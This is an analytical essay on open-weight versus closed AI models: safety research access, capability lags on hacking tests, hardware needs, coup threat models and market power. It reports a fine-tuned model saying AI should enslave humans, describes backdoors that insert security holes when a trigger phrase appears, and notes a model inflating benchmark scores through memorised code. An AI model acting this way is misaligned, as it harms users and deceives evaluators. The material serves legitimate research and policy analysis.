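A hospital that has a model's weights can do at least three things that a customer of a closed model cannot. It can repeat a test on exactly the same model next year, since nobody else can change the file. It can look at the model's internal calculations while the model writes a letter. It can also retrain the model, altering any of the weights, and see how its behavior changes.

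Two studies from 2025 show how much difference this makes to safety research. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user about them. Although the training covered only code, the model began to give alarming answers on other subjects, including that AI should enslave humans. It did so about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions.

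The researchers trained GPT-4o, a closed model, through a service that OpenAI sells to customers. They found a serious and unexpected problem without having the weights, but they could not see what the training had changed inside the model.

In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on bad medical advice until it gave harmful answers on other subjects too. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations during harmful and harmless answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a pattern that marked the difference between the two kinds of answers.

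They then removed the pattern by measuring how strongly it was present in the activations at each step of the calculation and subtracting that amount. The harmful answers became much rarer. Removing the same pattern also worked on other versions of the model they had trained on different kinds of bad advice, which suggests that the versions had gone wrong in a similar way internally.

Nobody could run this experiment through an ordinary paid interface, because it returns text and keeps the activations on the provider's servers. OpenAI's researchers did a comparable study of GPT-4o and found an internal feature associated with a "toxic persona" that strongly influenced the bad behaviour. A closed developer can therefore study its own model this way, but outsiders have to trust the reported results or ask the developer for access.

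The Qwen study is limited evidence about the most dangerous systems. The model it examined has about 14 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and a pattern that explains a fault in a small model may not explain one in a large model. Researchers with enough processors can now repeat the work on K3 itself, though few university departments have that many.

Retraining can also remove a fault that outsiders have found. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, users quickly noticed that it avoided subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. Perplexity, an American AI search company that later signed the letter, retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the new version. Stanley says that more training could probably undo the censorship if DeepSeek had taught the model to stay silent about things it had already learned. The censorship would be harder to correct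 if DeepSeek had removed the facts from the original training text. He points out that outsiders could not even try to correct a closed model this way.

Researchers who test a model through an interface may also not know what produced the answer. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its software sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, according to AI Central's *Grounded*. Anthropic told users when this happened, but not when it limited help with AI development. A researcher trying to measure how well Fable could find software flaws would often have been measuring Opus 4.8 instead.

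For a hospital, testing the complete service can still be the right choice, because its filters also affect patients and the weights alone would not show how well those filters work. An outside evaluator wants to test both the complete service and the model without its protections. The British tests of OpenAI's Astra with the hacking filters switched off show that a closed developer can allow this, but the developer chooses which evaluators to invite.

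### What inspection does not show

James Landay, director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" in HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). Without the training data, researchers cannot trace a model's cultural assumptions to their source or check how fairly the data represents different groups of people. Landay wants universities to build fully open models, which would bring money and influence to institutes like his, but his point about the data still holds.

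Weights can also hide behaviour. Somebody who controls part of the training can teach a model to act normally until a certain phrase appears, and then to write code with a security hole. In ordinary software, a careful reader could find the check for that phrase in the source code. A model has no such line to read, because the behaviour comes from many weights acting together. Testers can look for suspicious activations, but they cannot try every possible phrase, so a clean result does not prove the model is safe.

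This weakens the signatories' comparison with open-source software, which they say has shown that transparency can be more secure than obscurity. Programmers can read source code, agree on what is wrong with a line and replace it. Inspecting a model's weights still helps, but programmers mostly have to experiment with them, and fixing one behaviour may disrupt another.

Outsiders can learn more about the internals of an open model than of a closed one, but the weights do not show how people use their copies. The developer has no logs from machines it does not run, so it learns less about the model's effects in the world.

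Konwinski writes that "safety is error correction", and compares AI with medicine and aviation, where people made progress by openly finding mistakes. Open weights make mistakes easier to find. But aviation authorities can also ground every aircraft of a faulty type until its owners repair it, and nobody can take every downloaded copy of a faulty model out of use.

### Do open models fail separately?

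Engineers avoid a single point of failure by adding a second system that is unlikely to fail at the same time. Suppose a hospital has two models check each prescription, and each misses one dangerous dose in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss about one dangerous dose in 10,000. But if a shared flaw causes their mistakes, both will miss the same one in a hundred, and the second model won't catch any dose the first one misses.

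Many open models share their origins. By August 2025, developers had published more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 38,000 of Mistral's, according to AI Frontiers. Brooks presents the figures as a sign of how much people experiment, but they also mean that hundreds of thousands of apparently different models descend from three families. A bias or hidden trigger in one of the originals could pass into many of its descendants, although retraining would remove some of these faults.

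Models with different origins also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more similar between models from the same company or with the same design. But the larger and more accurate models had strongly correlated errors even when they had different developers and designs.

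Closed models have this problem too, so the finding does not favour either side. But it means that having many models is poor evidence that they are independent of one another. Distillation may make this worse. If Moonshot trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model, as White House officials allege, K3 may have picked up some of that model's mistakes along with its abilities.

Users of open models also share a dependence on the sites that distribute them. Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face, and an attacker who tampered with a popular file there could reach many users at once. In IT Brew's *Are open-source and open-weight AI models worth the risk?*, Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security, which sells protection against such attacks, says that criminals can plant malicious code in model libraries and that hurried staff may not check what they download.

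The signatories' argument is stronger for failures of the service that delivers a model. An outage, a price rise or an order to one company can affect all of its customers on the same day, but copies on separate machines will not stop together for any of those reasons. A flaw in the model itself is in every copy, and each owner has to repair it separately. Open weights therefore protect a hospital better against losing its model than against a mistake that many other hospitals' models also make.

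### What a local copy would have saved in June

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off access to the models. By about ten o'clock on the evening of 12 June, software that called either model got an error message pointing to Opus 4.8, AI Central reported. A hospital running Kimi K2.7 on its own servers, including one in Kenya or Brazil, would have kept producing discharge letters as usual.

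Neither hospital could have kept Fable, though, because Anthropic has never published its weights. An open model would have protected them only if they already used one or had one ready as a replacement. Krikorian recommends having an open replacement ready, even for companies that mainly use a closed model. The hospitals would still have had to accept weaker answers on some tasks and check that their instructions worked on the new model.

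Anthropic's older models also stayed available, so a hospital could have fallen back on Opus 4.8 without an open model. In June, customers mainly lost the newest abilities, which a local copy of an open model could not have replaced. A local copy would have mattered much more if the government had ordered Anthropic to stop serving customers altogether. Landay thinks the June order gives an idea of how governments could use access to closed models as leverage in trade disputes. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, values open models partly because they make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information and services.

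A government can still forbid a hospital to use the model on its servers. Only weeks later, the US government was considering bans on particular Chinese models. An American hospital would have had to obey such a ban, even though its copy would still have worked. Local copies therefore protect users much better against a foreign government or a supplier than against their own government.

An open release also doesn't guarantee that the next version will be available on the same terms. RedMonk (2026), an analyst firm that studies software developers, found that several companies had changed their release terms from one model to the next. Meta moved from the open-weight Llama to the closed Muse Spark, and Moonshot released K3 under a more restrictive licence than K2. A hospital that relied on Llama can keep the copy it has, but that copy will become less useful as medicine advances and competing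 models improve.

### What local running adds

People sometimes credit open weights with benefits that come only from running the model locally. Brooks writes that a closed provider can offer only "parchment guarantees" of privacy, meaning promises on paper, while open models offer technical ones. An open model does give a hospital a technical guarantee against the original developer, which never sees what the hospital's staff type. But if a hosting company runs the model, the hospital again depends on a contract.

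If the hospital runs the model on its own hardware, it can check that no provider is receiving or logging the notes by disconnecting the machine from the internet and seeing whether the model still writes the letters. A local model also keeps working when a cable or a data centre fails. Brookings adds that local models avoid the delay of sending data to a distant server and back, which matters for a car or a rescue drone.

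Privacy can still be lost through the software around the model, which Krikorian calls the harness. This software controls what the model may read, remember and do. If it searches the web or saves notes to an online account, it sends information out of the building even when the model runs locally. Krikorian thinks the large closed developers are now trying to lock in customers through the harness, and he compares the result to farmers who own their tractors while the manufacturer controls the software. Running the model locally protects patients from an outside company but not staff from their employer, because the hospital's managers can read everything on its servers.

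Nobody can withdraw a local model remotely or change its price. Fable's subscribers had no such protection. *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (Mehta, 2026) reported that one week after the model came back, Anthropic was about to remove it from ordinary subscriptions and charge for it by use. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines still pays for electricity, repairs and staff, but it can plan for those costs.

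An organization that runs an open model locally decides when to change versions. This is useful for work that needs careful checking. For example, a hospital that has tested a model on thousands of old cases can keep using that exact version. But it can also keep using a faulty version, because nobody can make it install a fix.

### A model of one's own

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks these advantages come from ownership. In his post *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that open weights are the only way for users to truly own an AI. OpenAI and Anthropic let people use their models for a time, under rules that the companies write and can change. If AI becomes as important as he expects, he thinks open weights could determine whether people enter that future as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". Brooks made the same comparison a year earlier,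 when he warned of "digital feudalism".

A contract could give customers some of this security. Anthropic could promise a hospital the same model at the same price for ten years and agree to pay damages if it broke the promise. Such a contract would have been little help on 12 June, when the government gave the order and Anthropic had to obey it. In that respect, Alexander is right that having the file is different from having a right to the service.

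People who download an open model still don't fully own it. Moonshot's licence limits what some businesses may do with K3, and people who can't afford the hardware can't run it. Alexander adds that people with open weights can use a model but mostly cannot improve on it, because training a better one takes far more computing power. He used to worry that anyone with an open model could become a leading developer. The computing power required is one reason he now finds open release less frightening.

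He calls himself neutral on open weights. He doubts that open release of powerful models can last, because criminals can retrain them and governments will probably ban them after the first serious attack. He thinks there are ways to stay free without open weights, though they are fewer and harder. But he does not want to fight for a ban in advance, and he thinks supporters of openness should have the chance to prove him wrong.

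## How close do open and local models come to the closed frontier?

Alexander is also less frightened of open models because they usually lag behind closed ones. In his post on Astral Codex Ten, he says the best closed models have been about six months ahead of the best open ones for several years. If a new ability turns out to be dangerous, people will have had those months to prepare before anyone can download it. In measurements from 2026, the lag ranged from about three to eight months, depending on the model and the test.

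### How researchers measure the lag

A capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the first closed model that did at least as well as the open one, and counting the months between their release dates. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) did this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. When GLM-5.2 came out, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The lag can therefore be short even when the difference in ability is large, if closed models have improved quickly.

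A lag measured from one release can also be unusual. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, instead averages the lag over many days. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model then available and counted back to the last date when the world's leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

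The estimated lag depends heavily on what "not significantly better" means. Because the scores are estimates, Epoch recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of those recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher than the older leader's, the average lag rose to six months.

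For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. K2.6 had not caught up under the stricter rule, but the margins of error overlap enough that the looser rule could treat the two as equal. A four-month lag is therefore a generous estimate for open models, and six months is probably closer.

### What the government institutes found

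The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs its own tests of AI models. It estimates a model's ability from the tasks the model solves and how hard those tasks were for other models, so it can compare models that took different tests. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was about level overall with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it, and about level at hacking tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it. CAISI had previously found a longer overall lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

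In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. It used 70 short tasks, each needing a particular skill, and several simulated networks that a model had to attack from beginning to end. Attacking one of these, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, as it did in CAISI's tests, but on the long attack it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

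| Who measured | What they tested | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | The best available each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| yaroslavvb | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
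| AISI | Hacking, long attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed. AISI warned that the narrowing might not continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking that AISI had recorded, and neither GLM-5.2 nor V4-Pro had matched them.

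### Why the estimates differ

Some of the difference comes from the tasks, because a model in a long attack has to keep to a plan and recover from its mistakes, so one weakness can stop it early. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long job. AISI also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than short tasks.

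Public benchmarks probably also overstate how capable open models are. Epoch thinks open developers may work harder at raising their scores on well-known tests, since their models tend to do worse on private ones. CAISI's results fit this. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing individual faults in software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 81%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting whole programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 78%. The tasks differ, so PortBench being private may not explain all of the larger gap. But Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

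Sometimes a model scores well because it has memorized part of the answer. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, the next model in the series, to find flaws deliberately added to public code. A model that has memorized the original code can detect what changed. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reported that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful attempts that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorization can distort the scores of both open and closed models.

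CAISI tested the closed models with their outer filters switched off to measure the most they could do, but a hospital that buys GPT-5.5 gets the filters too. On tasks the filters block, an open model may trail the version on sale by less than CAISI's figures suggest, or even do better.

CAISI is an American agency evaluating Chinese rivals of American companies, which is a reason to look for other evidence. In separate tests, AISI found GLM-5.2 comparable to the same Anthropic model at hacking, although the two institutes work together.

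### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

The estimates for GLM-5.3 vary in the same way. CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed it at least half a year behind the closed frontier. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) made a more alarming comparison, likening it to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced only about four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3.

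*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on one test of attacks on the Chrome browser's code, and Mythos Preview in 56. Anthropic sells closed models and gains when buyers and governments worry about open ones. A near tie on one test also doesn't show that two models are equally good at everything.

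The gap between open and closed models depends on the task. On Z.ai's own figures, reported by KrASIA, its open model GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, at finding flaws in software (84.5% against 83.8%). By that measure, open models had caught up within about two months of Mythos 5's release. But GLM-5.3 was still far behind at building working attacks from flaws, scoring 54.4% against 78% for Mythos 5.

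Even an open model's release date is debatable, because its developer may announce it before publishing the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai's customers could use the model two weeks before anyone could run it on their own machine.

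Kimi K3 did worse in official tests than Moonshot's own results suggested. The joint UK AISI / CAISI assessment found that it reached step 17 of the attack in "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the whole attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two strongest closed models finished it in six and seven out of ten. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's overall score for hacking came from a single benchmark.

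### Models that nobody outside can use

All of these lags are measured from a closed model's release, but its developer has had the model for longer. OpenAI was restricting internal work on GPT-6 Astra nearly four weeks before customers got access, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Epoch counts only models with enough public test results, so it warns that its estimate may be too low.

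Suppose a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after that. Customers see a lag of four months, but the open model arrived seven months after the company's own staff began using theirs. Open developers have unreleased models too, but these do not help anyone who relies on downloads. Outsiders rarely know how long a company has had its best model, so they usually cannot work out the full lag.

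### What fits on which machine

The best open models are also too large for most people to run at home, because a computer has to hold a model's weights in memory while running it. The memory needed, in bytes, is the number of weights times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion weights at 4 bits each needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes (GB).

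Quantisation, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits after training, shrinks the file and speeds up the model but can make its answers a little worse. In *Local AI Governance*, a review of research on models that people run themselves, Sokhansanj (2025) concludes that quantised models are still good enough for typical uses.

| Model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Memory at 8 bits | A machine that holds the 4-bit version |
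|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small open model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 30 GB | A laptop with 32 GB |
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | 744 GB | A workstation with 512 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 TB | 2.8 TB | A server with eight 288 GB processors |

These figures cover only the weights. The machine also needs working memory for the text in progress, which grows with the length of the text and the number of users. A laptop with 16 GB would therefore struggle with a 15 GB model. Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 GB in 2025, which is enough to run GLM-5.2 for one or two users who can tolerate slow responses, but not for a busy hospital. A server with eight Nvidia H200 processors has 1,128 GB (141 GB each), which would hold GLM-5.2 at 8 bits but is too small for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 needs as much memory as GLM-5.2 because Z.ai built it on the same base model, according to its Hugging Face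 page, *GLM-5.3*.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to compute each token. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each token. At 4 bits per weight, the computer reads about 1.5 GB from memory for each token instead of 17.5 GB. A laptop that reads 100 GB a second could produce at most about 67 tokens a second, compared with fewer than six if it had to read all the weights. The laptop still has to store all 35 billion weights, but Sokhansanj explains that some can stay in ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than the memory on a graphics card.

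The lag is longer for models that fit on home computers. In August 2025, Epoch's *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (Somala and Emberson) found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. More recent scores are consistent with that. Alibaba's 35-billion-weight Qwen model, running on the company's own servers, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, so the Qwen model was at least ten months behind the frontier.

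People sometimes confuse this lag with the lag for large open models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reports that Epoch estimates a lag of six months to a year for open-weight models in general, but cites Somala and Emberson, who apparently measured only small models.

The official estimates also come from tests on large machines. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on data-centre processors. A hospital that compressed it to 4 bits to run on a workstation would get slower and perhaps slightly worse answers. On a laptop, the hospital would have to use a much smaller model, roughly as good as the best closed models of a year ago.

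### What a few months are worth

A lag in months is easier to interpret as a difference in the work a model can do. One common measure is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that length doubles every four months for the best closed models, a model four months behind can manage tasks half as long. In general, the ratio of task lengths is 2^(lag / doubling time), so the best closed models could manage tasks about 3.4 times as long as a model seven months behind, and 8 times as long as one twelve months behind.

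If the best closed model could complete 16-hour tasks half the time, an open model four months behind would have the same success rate on 8-hour tasks, and one seven months behind would have it on tasks of a little under 5 hours. A model on a laptop, a year behind, would have it on tasks of about 2 hours.

This calculation assumes that progress is steady and that open models are as far behind on long tasks as on the benchmarks, though AISI's results suggest they are further behind. The answer also depends heavily on the doubling time. A seven-month lag is a factor of 2 if the doubling time is seven months, and about 5 if it is three months.

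The difference in task length can grow even if open models stay the same number of months behind. While the frontier moves from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour ones, an open model four months behind moves from 4-hour tasks to 8-hour ones, so the difference grows from four hours to eight. This may not matter to the hospital, because a discharge letter takes a doctor a few minutes and the open model could already write one. The extra hours matter for work that only the closed model can finish, such as a long attack on a network.

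### Could an older model restrain whoever has the newest?

Some supporters of open models hope these models will keep a few companies or officials from gaining too much power. The most extreme case is a coup, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought examined in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

Davidson and his co-authors start from the fact that people who want to seize power have always needed help. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep ministries running, and a coup can fail when enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do most of that work, a small group would need far fewer willing people. Davidson and his co-authors worry about systems built to obey one leader, systems with a secret loyalty that testers fail to notice, and a few people having sole access to AI that is better than human experts at hacking, designing weapons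 and planning strategy.

Nobody has carried out such a coup, and the argument concerns systems more capable than today's. But the risk would exist even if those systems always followed instructions, because an ambitious person in charge of one could use it to try to seize power, as many people have tried to do without AI.

Open weights would help most against sole access. If the company or the government cut journalists, judges and opposition parties off from the closed model, they could still use a good open one to check official claims or secure their computers.

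How much that helps depends on the lag. Davidson and his co-authors worry most that a developer could pull far ahead if AI began to speed up AI research, and open weights would be least useful in that situation. In the calculation above, a doubling time of one month would turn a seven-month lag into a factor of 128. The people planning the coup could also use models they had never released.

Like Alexander, AISI sees the lag as time to prepare, in its case for people who defend computer networks. Both assume that whoever has the newest models will use the lead to protect others, but someone planning a coup would have the same months when nobody else could match them.

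### Weights without chips

Even a perfect copy of the newest model would not make two sides equal if one of them could run far more copies. Suppose a server with eight processors can run Kimi K3 on 50 tasks at once. A newspaper with one server would have the equivalent of 50 assistants, while a company with 100,000 processors, enough for 12,500 such servers, would have 625,000. These numbers are illustrative, but the ratio between the two sides does not depend on how many tasks a server can handle.

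Running many copies of a model matters because many jobs can be divided among them. Thousands of copies can search different programs for flaws, read different intercepted messages or write to different voters at the same time. The owner of the chips can also use them to train the next model.

Renting machines reduces the difference for a while. AISI estimated that one long hacking run, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. Ten thousand runs would cost about $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and $12,000 with DeepSeek. A newspaper could probably afford the cheaper model for an urgent investigation, but the newspaper would again depend on someone else's machines, which is a serious weakness in a political crisis.

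### When an older model is enough

Supporters can reply that most people never need the newest model. Sokhansanj (2025) judged that local models were good enough to summarise documents, do routine programming and answer questions about a user's own files. The case for larger open models is stronger now. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, says that nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

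Some experts choose an older model when they could use a newer one. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes AI researchers who were still using GLM-5.2 weeks after its release because it was fast and simple. Some ran it on their own organisation's machines to make it even faster. These are one newsletter writer's contacts, and a few weeks is a short test, but people who work on frontier AI would know what they were giving up.

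This is a good answer for a hospital, because its letters need only be accurate enough and do not get worse when another hospital uses a better model.

The reply is much weaker when people are competing. A model that finds most of the flaws in a network is very useful, but much less so once an opponent has a model that finds the rest. In a struggle for power, the strongest check on the leading developer may be another closed developer. In April 2026 OpenAI's best model scored 159 on Epoch's index, while Google and Anthropic each had one at about 156 and the best open model was at about 152. Google and Anthropic also had the chips to run their models on a huge scale. But they would have to be willing to resist the leader, and the public could do little to make them.

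## Do open models spread power or move it to other companies?

Open models may do more to limit a company's power in ordinary business than in a coup, because a customer who dislikes one supplier can leave. But a hospital that drops OpenAI for an open-weight model still has to buy or rent processors, download the model from a host and wait for someone else to train the next version. Sceptics argue that this keeps the hospital dependent on large technology companies.

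### What a release leaves out

The best-known sceptical case is *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (Widder, Whittaker and West, Nature, 2024). Widder, Whittaker and West accept that open models let outsiders examine, reuse and extend AI, but conclude that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power. Publishing a model's weights does not give other companies the computing power, data, labour, development tools and access to customers they also need. An earlier draft of the paper, *Open (For Business)* (2023), criticised companies for often using "open" as marketing. Meredith Whittaker works at the Signal Foundation, and Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies.

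Their point about computing power still holds. Nvidia has the largest share of the AI chip market. A hospital that replaces Claude with Kimi K3 stops paying Anthropic, but some of its money will probably go to Nvidia either way. Nvidia's main competitors include Google, Broadcom and AMD, which are also very large companies.

The point about data holds too, except for the few fully open models, because other developers keep their training text to themselves.

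The cost of labour is a weaker barrier to new AI developers than it was. Developers pay people to write example answers, grade a model's replies and label harmful text, and a rich company can afford more of this work. But a newcomer can get some of the benefit without hiring those people by using distillation, which means training on the outputs of a finished model. If the White House is right, the start-up Moonshot did this with a model from one of the richest developers.

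Most of the tools for building and training models are free, and large companies started several of them, including Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Widder and colleagues think this helps the companies, because outsiders learn to build things that fit their systems. Meta handed PyTorch to a foundation in 2022, which limits Meta's control. In December 2025, Nvidia bought SchedMD, which makes open-source software that helps run supercomputers. Specialists feared losing access to the software, and Nvidia promised to keep it open.

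Open weights probably help most with reaching customers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google already have contracts with many large organisations, which makes it easy to sell them hosted models. But a small firm such as Together AI can host the same open models and compete on price, whereas it would need Anthropic's permission to offer Claude.

### Why nobody can fork Kimi K3

*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024), a Lawfare article by an engineer and two law professors, argues that open weights do not work like Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. Supporters of open models often compare the two. Linux has no single owner who can take it away, and many companies improve it together.

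Programmers share control of open-source software in two ways. They can propose changes to a project, as Intel and AMD do when they want Linux to run well on their chips. If they dislike where the project is going, they can copy the source code and develop it separately, which is called forking. Apple built the core of its Mac operating system from open-source code that other people had written.

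Weights allow much less. Training compresses an enormous amount of text into numbers and loses information, so nobody can recover the text from the numbers. Nobel and colleagues compare this to working out a recipe from a finished cake. A hospital can train Kimi K3 further on its own letters, but it cannot correct an error in the original data and retrain the model, or move what the model has learned into a different design. Nobel and colleagues conclude that outsiders could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3, because Meta had not released the training data. Llama's users therefore had to wait for Meta to decide on the next version.

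They are still right about the data, but they may have underestimated what outsiders can do with weights alone. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made it much better at hacking, so later training can improve a model a lot. Another company with enough processors could in principle try the same on the public weights, though it would lack Z.ai's data and methods.

Nobel and colleagues also worried that Meta would control how open models developed, but that control did not last. By February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models had 942 million downloads on Hugging Face and Llama had 476 million, according to Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*. For a hospital that only wants a good model, switching to a rival model family serves much the same purpose as a fork, but this option depends on several developers continuing to publish their weights.

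### Why companies give weights away

One motive is to sell something else. Suppose a business will pay $100 for a job, and $60 of that goes to the model's developer and $40 to the owner of the machines. If the model becomes free, the business can spend the whole $100 on machines and get more work done. The numbers are invented, but they show why Nvidia wants good free models to exist. It publishes its own, called Nemotron. In August 2026 it also agreed a $6 billion deal with Poolside, a coding start-up, to support open AI in the United States, according to Mint's *What would Jensen Huang’s Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*

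Another motive for releasing a model openly is to hurt a rival, which Meta could afford to do because of its advertising income. A free model of similar quality forces companies that sell access to charge less or offer something better. The Llama 3.2 licence also protected Meta from the large competitors most able to use Llama against it, by requiring any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

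Carey reports, from Mozilla's research, that a Chinese State Council directive promotes open-weight releases to spread Chinese models abroad and reduce dependence on closed American ones. Chinese developers also sell access to the models they give away, so a release is partly an advertisement. In July 2026, customers of Vercel, a web hosting company, paid more than eleven times as much per token for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 as for DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's licence may help keep Kimi K3's price up, because large hosts need a separate agreement with Moonshot before they can compete with it.

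### Who could stop

A company that publishes weights because doing so is profitable can stop when that changes. Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed in April 2026. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer with open weights and promised more such models soon, according to an article reposted on Campfyre. Customers who had planned around Llama could not have predicted either decision.

The supply of new open models now depends mostly on China. Chinese open models handle more than 60% of the traffic among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. A policy change in Beijing or a ban in Washington could cut American buyers off from much of the new supply. This dependence is milder than relying on one closed provider, because buyers would keep the models they had already downloaded and could choose among several Chinese developers. However, a government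 can give orders to all of those developers at once.

Nvidia may soon own Hugging Face, the main place where people find open models. It agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for $12.93 billion and expects to close the deal in the first half of 2027. In October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI and how Nvidia might use the site to harm rivals (NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*). Nvidia says Hugging Face will keep working with other chipmakers and cloud companies. The inquiry may not lead to any action.

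Nvidia could not cut off access to the models, since anyone with a copy can usually post it on another site. It could have more influence over which models people notice and which chips they find easiest to use. Its support for openness may also depend heavily on Jensen Huang. When he briefly left as chief executive in November, Mint reported doubts about whether Nvidia would keep the same strategy. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, promised to keep fighting for open AI whoever was in charge.

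### A third of use and four percent of revenue

Even if the supply of open models is fragile, a good one could limit what closed developers charge while it remains available. The size of this effect depends partly on how many customers would use it. Mozilla said in July 2026 that open models handled about a third of real-world AI use but accounted for only 4% of the revenue, though both figures need some explanation.

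The third is a share of tokens passing through OpenRouter, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026). The figure seems to date from 2025. A Mozilla opinion article in Fortune (2026) cited a study by OpenRouter and Andreessen Horowitz in which open models rose from 1–2% of tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% by mid-2025.

The 4% probably comes from *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025), which also used OpenRouter's records. Nagle and Yue measured how many tokens each model processed and how much customers paid for them. On average, closed models accounted for 80% of the tokens and about 96% of the spending. Frank Nagle is an economic adviser to the Linux Foundation, which signed July's letter.

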